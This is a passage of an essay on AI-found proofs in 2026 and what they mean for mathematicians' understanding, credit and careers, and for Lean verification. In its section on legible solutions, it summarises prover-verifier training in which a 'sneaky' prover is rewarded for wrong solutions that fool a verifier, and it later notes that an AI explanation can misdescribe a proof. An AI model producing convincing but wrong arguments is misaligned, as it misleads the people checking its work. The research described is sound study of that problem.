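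Cârstea and Oksanen's own project shows how hard it is to tell the difference. The Calderón problem asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine its interior. OpenAI had proved a general theorem of this kind but had not checked the proof in Lean. Cârstea and Oksanen produced a checked proof for the special case of a three-dimensional ball. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents started from OpenAI's manuscript but were free to depart from it.

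Cârstea and Oksanen's paper states the theorem precisely and explains how to check the code, but does not outline the argument. They may understand the argument very well, but readers learn only that the theorem is true and would have to find the idea behind the proof elsewhere. It is also unclear whether their work counts as using a proof without its author's help, since a model from the same company did much of it.

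### When people rewrite the proof first

Other researchers have worked through an AI system's ideas before publishing them. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had been trying to find such an algorithm for decades.

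The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify what OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had found. Unlike Alpöge, they took on explaining the result before they released it. If their description is accurate, at least three people understood the algorithm on the day it appeared.

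*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a similar paper from November, goes into more detail about who did what. It is about another problem on spanning trees. Given a spanning tree of a network, every link of the network can be rerouted along the tree. The congestion of the tree is the largest number of routes that share one of its links. For example, if the network is a ring, removing one link leaves a spanning tree. The removed link must be rerouted the long way round, so every remaining link carries two routes, its own and the detour, and the congestion is 2. In a complicated network, it is hard to find a tree with low congestion.

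Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of the algorithm and showed that the problem is hard. The human researchers then simplified how the algorithm breaks up the network, replaced one of its subroutines, and connected the hardness result to earlier work. They wrote the manuscript themselves and used another AI model to proofread it.

Replacing part of an algorithm is better evidence of understanding than checking each line, because it requires knowing what that part is for. It helped that at least some of the researchers had been discussing this problem for a couple of years and already had the background that readers of Thurston's papers often lacked. But these accounts come from the researchers themselves, and nobody has tested how well other people can learn the results from the papers.

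Anthropic and OpenAI released two proofs of another major theorem on 23 November, a few hours apart. Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979 that certain quantities are much harder to compute than others that look similar. For example, the determinant of a $2\times2$ table with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ is $ad-bc$, and its permanent is $ad+bc$. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table, but they depend on the minus signs, and Valiant thought that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent.

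Both companies proved him right, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Lean had verified both proofs. Anthropic showed that computing the permanent of an $n\times n$ table by additions and multiplications takes at least about $\exp(c(\log n)^{4/3})$ operations for a constant $c$. OpenAI proved the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since $n^k=\exp(k\log n)$, both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of $n$.

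Each proof came with a paper, so readers had far more to start from than with the Riemann hypothesis. They could also compare two arguments for the same theorem. By early December the proofs were less than two weeks old, which was too soon to judge whether complexity theorists had absorbed either one.

### Who is entering and who is leaving

In early December 2026, most of the figures that could show whether these results are driving people out of mathematics were not yet available. They would have to cover doctoral applications, students who changed topic, or abandoned projects, before and after the proofs appeared. Students who began doctorates that autumn had applied the previous winter, before any of these results, and applications for autumn 2027 were still open at many universities. Papers posted in November are even weaker evidence about people who quietly dropped a project in October.

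On 10 October, four days after OpenAI's release, the theoretical computer scientist Clément Canonne addressed *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (Canonne, 2026) to senior colleagues. He told them to stop brooding and look after their students, and quoted Omer Reingold's remark that it is a privilege to contemplate the end of one's profession from a tenured job. Both evidently thought that junior researchers were frightened, but this evidence is anecdotal. Frightened students may well stay, and neither Canonne nor Reingold reported how many were leaving.

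Six months before the proof, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis, largely because the problem was so intimidating. If few people work on related problems next year, one should compare that number with the earlier one before blaming AI. Foliation theory, by contrast, was already crowded when Thurston began proving his theorems.

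Some short-term evidence suggests that people are entering the field. Holtz is better known for her work on matrices and numerical analysis than for number theory, but she posted her derivation within two weeks. Two of the Lean proofs in Cârstea and Oksanen's list came from people who gave only their GitHub user names, LUOLINGc325 and LW56e2, and who may be professional number theorists, students or amateurs. Famous theorems normally attract interest, though, and foliation theory also attracted it around 1970. Whether the newcomers stay will depend on whether they find problems to work on.

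### Experts learning from stronger players

AI systems surpassed the best human players at chess and Go years before they overtook mathematicians, and researchers have studied what the players learned from the systems.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in the space of these lists that separated positions in AlphaZero's preferred line of play from positions in a weaker line. Such a direction might correspond to an idea about how to play, even one no human had named.

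Most such directions would be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them for ideas that were teachable and new. They trained another AI system on positions that illustrated an idea, then checked whether that system chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and kept the ideas that the human games did not explain well.

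In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess puzzles built around the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four improved. They learned mainly from well-chosen examples, without a written explanation of the ideas.

The study had only four players and no control group, so it cannot distinguish learning the ideas from getting used to the puzzles. The players may have just realised that the surprising move was often right. The researchers had also discarded ideas that were hard to teach, so the experiment does not measure what fraction of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does give some reason to think that the very best players can learn a small part of that knowledge.

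Go provides a much larger sample. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

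Since this is a historical comparison, other changes in the game could have contributed. Players may also have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that after a strong program became available to the public, players improved most in the early part of the game, and younger players improved more than older ones. Memorising is easiest early in the game, because the same opening positions keep coming up, so the larger improvement there fits imitation as well as understanding.

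Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even the best human player could not beat AI. His departure resembles the ones Thurston described, since someone else's dominance took away much of his reason to continue. But professional Go survived, and one famous player near the end of a long career is weak evidence of what beginners did.

### Making solutions easier to check

Chess puzzles and Go moves come with a stronger player's judgment, but in mathematics people usually also want an argument they can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied whether training an AI system to give correct answers also makes its arguments easier to follow. They asked people with limited time to judge whether the system's solutions to school-level mathematics problems were correct.

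Training the model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge. People made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model, probably because the training did not reward a clear step over an obscure one that led to the same answer.

The researchers then trained models against each other in a game:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
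2. A larger model, the prover, sometimes plays a "helpful" role, in which it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. At other times it plays a "sneaky" role, in which it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check, although no person had taken part in the game. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

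The problems were far easier than research mathematics, and a small verifier could plausibly stand in for a human reader. It is less clear what could stand in for a specialist reading a proof about theta lifts. The experiment also tested only whether participants could tell if a solution was right, not whether they could explain it to someone else or use its idea on a different problem.

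## What carries over to a far stronger prover, and what does not

Thurston could explain a proof to only one audience at a time, and after a few years he moved on to other subjects. An AI system can explain a proof to thousands of people at once, in terms that suit each of them, and can work on every field of mathematics at the same time. Of the two causes Thurston named, the difficulty of learning proofs may therefore matter less with AI than it did in foliations, but the loss of credit could be much worse.

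### Learning from a prover that answers questions

Topologists and analysts got stuck on different steps at the Bowdoin workshop, and one printed paper cannot suit both groups. An AI model can write a version for each, repeat a step as often as a reader likes, and fill in the background that Thurston's papers left out. Dana Moshkovitz got her first explanations of the Unique Games proof this way. If a proof is hard only because of how it is written, AI should make it much easier to learn than Thurston's proofs were.

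But a proof may contain no short idea to explain. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms. If we could compute, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide this by trying every possible proof up to that limit. So for any limit we can compute this way, some provable statement has only longer proofs. This is true even if proofs can introduce new definitions, because a program could search through those proofs too.

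This argument gives no information about any particular famous theorem. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certainly much longer than necessary, since Luke Sernau and his colleagues soon found a far shorter one.

A very long proof can also rest on a short idea. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by finding a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them, but none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. So there is no smallest such map, and therefore no such map at all. A reader can understand this argument in a few minutes, but the list had well over a thousand entries and nobody could check it by hand.

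Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests how a computer might make AI proofs easier to read. For his doctorate in the 1980s, he studied how people understand programs and built a system that replaced familiar patterns in a program with calls to named routines. He thinks a similar method could search equivalent proofs for a shorter one, where the length excludes anything already in a shared library of definitions and theorems. For example, a 50-line argument repeated 40 times takes up 2,000 lines, but stating it once as a lemma and citing it 40 times takes about 90. Some AI proofs may be hard to read only because of such repetition, in which case a computer could do much of the repair.

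Letovsky allows that criteria other than length may matter. Sernau's readers' edition of the Riemann proof is longer than his compact one. Thurston's list of ways to think about the derivative includes a comic example, number 37, which is a single sentence about a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle". It is short if one already has the right library, but it would baffle almost any calculus student. Thurston also gave examples of short names, such as "group" and "manifold", that replaced long technical descriptions and helped people think. How much a short statement helps depends on how much of the library its readers already know.

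### When credit disappears everywhere

People who left foliations could study surfaces or 3-manifolds instead, and many did. A prover that is strong in every field removes this option. In the earlier model of a student's choice, the alternative kept its value when the fast competitor arrived. If the competitor works in every field, the other branches of mathematics lose value too, and the remaining alternative is to leave mathematics.

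Hampshire (2026), who was just starting out, wrote about this prospect in July in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*. He had heard mathematicians console themselves that people could still interpret, teach and enjoy proofs found by AI. He replied that nobody would pay mathematicians to do this, because they are paid for theorems and their other work is valued mainly for the theorems it leads to. He was writing in distress and had no data on hiring, but the competition for jobs that Thurston described works in much the same way.

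People can also lose credit for work on theorems that others proved long before. Sidharth Hariharan and his colleagues had spent two years translating into Lean Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. They had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work. Then the company Math, Inc. finished the translation with its AI system Gauss, as Scientific American reported.

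David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that giving credit for theorems has always rewarded the wrong thing. He recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do so. Another of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a language to express it. That language was later used in a 700-page book, but he complains that mathematicians give no points for definitions and negative points for exposition. Collas, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), similarly calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and says the profession mistook them for its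 product.

If they are right, AI is destroying a poor measure of what mathematicians do. But Bessis's career suggests that the measure had some use. One of his new definitions was crucial to his solution of a classical problem. That solution made his reputation and gave other people a reason to think the definition was worth learning. If AI can prove famous theorems with or without good concepts, mathematicians will need some other way to tell which concepts are good.

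Ng (2026), a doctoral student in Bonn, opposes generative AI on environmental and ethical grounds but sets those objections aside for the sake of argument in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*. Ng proposes redefining a mathematician as someone who works towards human understanding of mathematics, with universities assigning credit accordingly. The great strength of this definition is that it does not depend on AI remaining bad at anything. Even if AI systems prove and explain everything better than people do, people may still not understand it.

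But a new definition will not guarantee funding for mathematicians. Ng wants them to explain their role to the public and to governments. Both may agree that understanding is the goal and still decide that it takes fewer mathematicians.

Another response is to deny AI any credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, objects to this passage. The rule would not have helped Hariharan's student, because denying an AI system credit for a theorem does not give any to a person who would have proved it later.

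### A prover that does not need colleagues

Thurston's remark that theorems are wasted if nobody learns them was partly practical. In the 1970s only people could draw consequences from a theorem about foliations, so the subject would have stopped if everyone had left. An AI system can cite a checked theorem in its next proof even if no one understands it, so AI systems could keep proving theorems in a field after all the mathematicians had left.

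One reason for Thurston to teach was that he needed other people to keep his subject alive. That reason is weaker for a company whose AI can extend its own results, though the company may still want mathematicians' approval or help.

In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, wrote that without mathematicians willing to develop them, AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive". AI systems can build on these ideas, so the claim is probably wrong if it means that nobody will. But it is true almost by definition if it means that the ideas will not become part of what people know.

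Thurston had written something similar on 30 October 2010, when someone on MathOverflow asked how an ordinary mathematician could contribute. In his answer, reprinted in *Thurston's Paean* (Pal, 2023), he wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and that mathematics exists only in a living community. The community's understanding can decay because experts retire, die or move on, and because people record ideas in symbols. Turning a concept into symbols is much easier than recovering the concept from them. A Lean proof preserves a result entirely in symbols, which Thurston considered hard to translate back into concepts. If AI systems become good at that translation, they could help people recover forgotten subjects, including much of what specialists in foliations knew in 1974.

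Thurston also thought that people could never run out of ideas that need clarifying, and AI is adding more. But many people left foliation theory while it still had plenty to clarify, so having plenty to clarify may not be enough to keep people in a field.

### What people want from a solved problem

The Fields medallists' strongest argument is that AI can solve a famous problem without the insight, shared understanding and training that used to come with a solution. A solution was a reliable sign that somebody had found a new insight. Other people then spent years presenting, discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn the result from a textbook. Advisers also chose problems partly for the skills a student would gain. The signatories accept that AI could also deepen mathematical understanding, and they call for urgent attention to the issue but not for a ban.

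Others do want to reserve some problems for people. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues against them in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but object that they would learn more by doing the experiments themselves. He argues that if solving a mathematical problem has value for the public, excluding AI delays that benefit, and if it has none, it is awkward to explain why anyone funds the research. He adds that people can study a readable proof whoever found it, and that solved problems usually lead to deeper ones.

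Some theorems are like a cure that works even if the doctor cannot explain it. The new algorithm for minimum spanning trees would run just as well if nobody had understood why. The analogy fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because mathematicians had spent more than a century working out what would follow if it were true, so much of the practical benefit did not have to wait for a proof. In his 2010 answer, Thurston doubted that even Fermat's Last Theorem or the Poincaré conjecture mattered much as statements, and thought their importance lay in the mathematics people developed while trying to prove them. Juhász's argument also assumes a readable proof, which the Riemann hypothesis did not have when Alpöge announced it.

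Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he explains that some mathematicians, himself included, seek understanding in order to solve problems, while for others understanding is the goal. He did not want to tell the first group that they had the wrong temperament.

Gowers tells a story from his childhood that supports part of the declaration. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

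$$1,\,8,\,27,\,64,\,125\;\to\;7,\,19,\,37,\,61\;\to\;12,\,18,\,24\;\to\;6,\,6.$$

Gowers discovered that taking repeated differences of the $n$th powers always leads to the constant $n!$, which for cubes is $3!=6$. This got him no closer to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but playing with polynomials helped him understand them much better later. He did not know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So working on a solved problem can still teach someone a great deal, though it is unlikely to earn them a doctorate.

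Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the objections to AI will age badly, because standards of understanding have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual can fully absorb, and suggests that interpreting an AI proof may take a community of mathematicians. This standard is sensible because a community can absorb a proof even if no single member knows all of it. But Daniel Gorenstein's classification team had theorems to prove, and a community that only interprets proofs would need some other reason to form.

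### What a Lean check guarantees

People can already rely on many theorems that nobody has absorbed, because a computer has checked the proofs. In 1994 Thurston thought that formal proofs were, for the present, "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". He had written a lot of software, and judged that getting a program to work takes a standard of correctness a couple of orders of magnitude higher than mathematicians expect of a proof. He thought small pieces of mathematics would be easy enough to formalise, but formalising more would require people to make a huge number of definitions compatible, rewrite all the old papers they relied on, and spend much of their time on international standards commissions. He also thought the existing way of checking proofs worked well, because mathematicians were good at noticing weak points in an argument, though poor at checking formal correctness.

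Thurston nevertheless called formalisation a very worthwhile project, and predicted that interactive programs for it would before long be part of mathematicians' normal working environment. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used one such program, Coq, to check the four-colour theorem. Defector's *What gets left out of math's new era* recounts that an earlier computer proof had left the theorem's status somewhat uncertain.

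Thurston was right that making definitions compatible is a burden. Lean's users dealt with it by building a large shared library, and AI systems now do much of the tedious translation. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that the AI system Gauss helped finish formalizing the eight-dimensional proof in five days and the much larger 24-dimensional one in two weeks.

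The history of the four-colour theorem also helps test Thurston's view that the controversy was less about doubts than about understanding. The 2005 check answered the doubts but did not make the long list of cases any easier to understand. Anyone still dissatisfied after that wanted understanding, as Thurston had said.

Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, quote Thurston's view that humanly understandable proofs are what is "most important to us", and point out that people forget he was defending his own work when he wrote this. That is a reason for caution about what he claimed on behalf of other mathematicians, but faster proof-checking does not refute his preference for proofs people can understand. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, similarly observes that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally asked what justifies a claim to knowledge, but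 people also want mathematics to give them understanding.

A Lean check establishes that a formal statement follows from a set of axioms, provided the checking program works correctly. In September the security company Trail of Bits described a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem pass the check. Lean's developers have fixed the bug in the next version, according to the company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Running a proof through several independently written checkers, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis, makes this sort of error much less likely.

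A formal statement can also differ from what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2-5$ is $0$. Someone who wants a theorem about the numbers below 5 might describe them by the condition $n-5<0$, which no natural number satisfies. Lean would then accept a proof that every such $n$ is greater than a million, because there are no cases to check. The proof is correct, so reading it more closely would not reveal the problem. Someone has to compare the statement with what its author meant.

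This comparison is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and uses well-known concepts. It is harder for a theorem that depends on dozens of new definitions. The Leiden Declaration, in a passage that Harriss and Stange quote, warns that people can introduce errors when they translate between computer code and ordinary mathematical language.

Lean also cannot check whether a theorem was worth proving. Thurston objected to the popular picture of mathematics as definitions, theorems and proofs because it does not explain where the questions come from. An AI system might suggest good questions, and Juhász expects that AI may soon get better at building theories as well as solving problems. But people still have to decide which questions they care about.

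### A pump whose proof nobody can follow

Engineers face similar limits when they use a verified system. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, notes that people already rely on programs nobody understands, such as neural networks that recognise cats or play chess. An engineer with a checked proof about a program knows more than those people do, but only about the property that was proved.

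Imagine that an AI system writes the control program for a hospital pump, together with a proof that it meets a written specification. Lean accepts the proof, but no engineer can follow it. Let $D(t)$ be the total amount of a drug, in millilitres, that the pump has delivered after $t$ hours. The specification is that

$$D(k+1)-D(k)\le 10\qquad\text{for every whole number }k.$$

The engineers wanted to limit the dose to 10 millilitres in any 60 minutes, but the formula limits it only within each clock hour. The pump could meet the specification and still deliver twice the intended limit, with 10 millilitres between 12:50 and 13:00 and another 10 between 13:00 and 13:10.

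The engineers can still work out a weaker guarantee for themselves. Any 60-minute period lies within two consecutive clock hours, and the pump never withdraws any of the drug, so the patient receives at most $10+10=20$ millilitres in that time.

| The engineers may conclude | They may not conclude |
|---|---|
| The program keeps to the clock-hour limit for every input in the formal model, including inputs nobody tested. | The pump delivers at most 10 millilitres in any 60 minutes. |
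| No 60-minute period brings more than 20 millilitres, as long as the pump behaves like the model. | The real motor, clock and flow sensor behave like the model. |
| Another program can rely on the limit without its author reading the proof. | The pump delivers any of the drug. A program that never starts the motor also meets the specification. |
| If a real pump breaks the clock-hour limit, something outside the proved program has failed, or the checker made a mistake. | Which part failed, or how to fix it. |
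| After a change to the program, a new checked proof restores the guarantee. | The old proof still applies after a small change. |

They also need a doctor to tell them whether 10 millilitres is a safe dose. Thurston remarked that large programs always seem to have bugs, however carefully people write and test them. A proof like this rules out bugs that would violate the specification, but not mistakes in the specification itself.

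The engineers can look for those mistakes without understanding the proof. They can ask the AI for a proof that the pump never exceeds 10 millilitres in any 60 minutes, or for a sequence of doses that breaks this limit. The sequence that starts at 12:50 would expose the error. But a person has to think of the question first, which is easier for someone who understands pumps and patients.

The lack of understanding becomes a bigger problem when the pump needs changes. Engineers who cannot tell which parts of the program matter have to ask the AI for new code and a new proof each time. This may work very well, but they then depend on access to a system that can do it.

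### Remedies and what they cost

AI companies could try to teach the concepts before announcing the theorems, as Thurston did with 3-manifolds. They could first release definitions, worked examples and easy special cases, as he did in his lecture notes. Khanna, Putterman and Song did part of this when they simplified and clarified an AI algorithm before posting it. The main drawback is that specialists have to spend time understanding a proof before others can see it. That could have taken years for the Riemann hypothesis, and a rival may publish first while a company waits.

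Thurston also had the concepts he needed before he began to teach, whereas someone may have to invent the concepts for explaining an AI proof after the proof exists. That would be research, and it might give some mathematicians the kind of work they fear losing.

Companies could also release theorems more slowly, so that other people have time to prove some of them. If a company announces a theorem but withholds the proof, it risks creating one of Jaffe and Quinn's dead areas. Bessis's experience suggests that even a remark on a slide can be enough to create one. If the company keeps the theorem itself secret, people may unknowingly spend years on a solved problem. They would learn from the attempt, as Gowers did, but many would feel cheated when they found out. If the theorem is useful, Juhász's objection also applies, because the public has to wait for it.

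A milder version is to publish a major theorem at once and leave the neighbouring problems to students for a year or two. The public would lose little, since the main result would be available. But every company with a strong prover would have to agree, and so would everyone who can use their models, because a single subscriber could break the agreement by using one to solve those problems.

Universities could give more credit for exposition. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, proposes rewarding what he calls motivated explanations. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) contrasts these with proofs, which may begin with a new definition. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may begin with a simple idea that is wrong and then repair it. It should also explain why the theorem is the right one to ask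 about. One can judge such an explanation by whether it makes clear where each new idea came from.

Sanderson admits that his proposal might look self-serving, though he works outside academia and would gain no academic credit from it. He also concedes that judging an explanation is more subjective than checking a proof: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." Hiring committees would have more room for favouritism and disagreement. AI systems can write explanations too, so credit for exposition may be no safer from them than credit for theorems.

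Institutions have not always supported this kind of work. Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and said his Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such projects. The Geometry Center in Minnesota, where Thurston helped develop new ways of communicating mathematics, made videos that have since drawn millions of views, but it operated only from 1991 to 1998. Harriss and Stange quote the chair of its board, who thought mathematicians had not been ready for it. That may be changing. Planet Musings (2026) describes a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October, where one working group discussed how to evaluate and share research.

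A more objective way to judge an explanation is to see whether its readers can solve new problems. One could give two groups of graduate students a theorem and its checked proof, and give one group the explanation as well. Both groups would work without AI on problems that the proof's method solves, and on a few similar-looking ones where it fails. This would test understanding more directly than the earlier experiments with chess puzzles and school mathematics.

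Such a test would be slow and take a lot of experts' time. A proof about theta lifts may have only a few dozen suitable readers in the world, and each might need months to prepare. If the same kinds of problems kept coming up, people would also start writing explanations that prepare readers for the test and little else.

A persuasive explanation can still misdescribe the proof. An AI model might, for example, describe a familiar textbook method when the code does something else. A made-up history does no harm as long as the mathematics is right, and Sanderson likes "discovery fiction", the physicist Michael Nielsen's term for an invented story of how someone could have found an idea. But if the explanation gives the wrong reason for a step, readers may try to use the method where it doesn't work.

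Lean can help catch some of these errors. Suppose an explanation claims that a step works because a certain function is bounded. One can delete that assumption from the code and see where the proof breaks. If the step still compiles, the explanation is wrong about this proof. If the step fails, the explanation may be right, or the proof may need the assumption only for a technicality, and a person still has to find out which.
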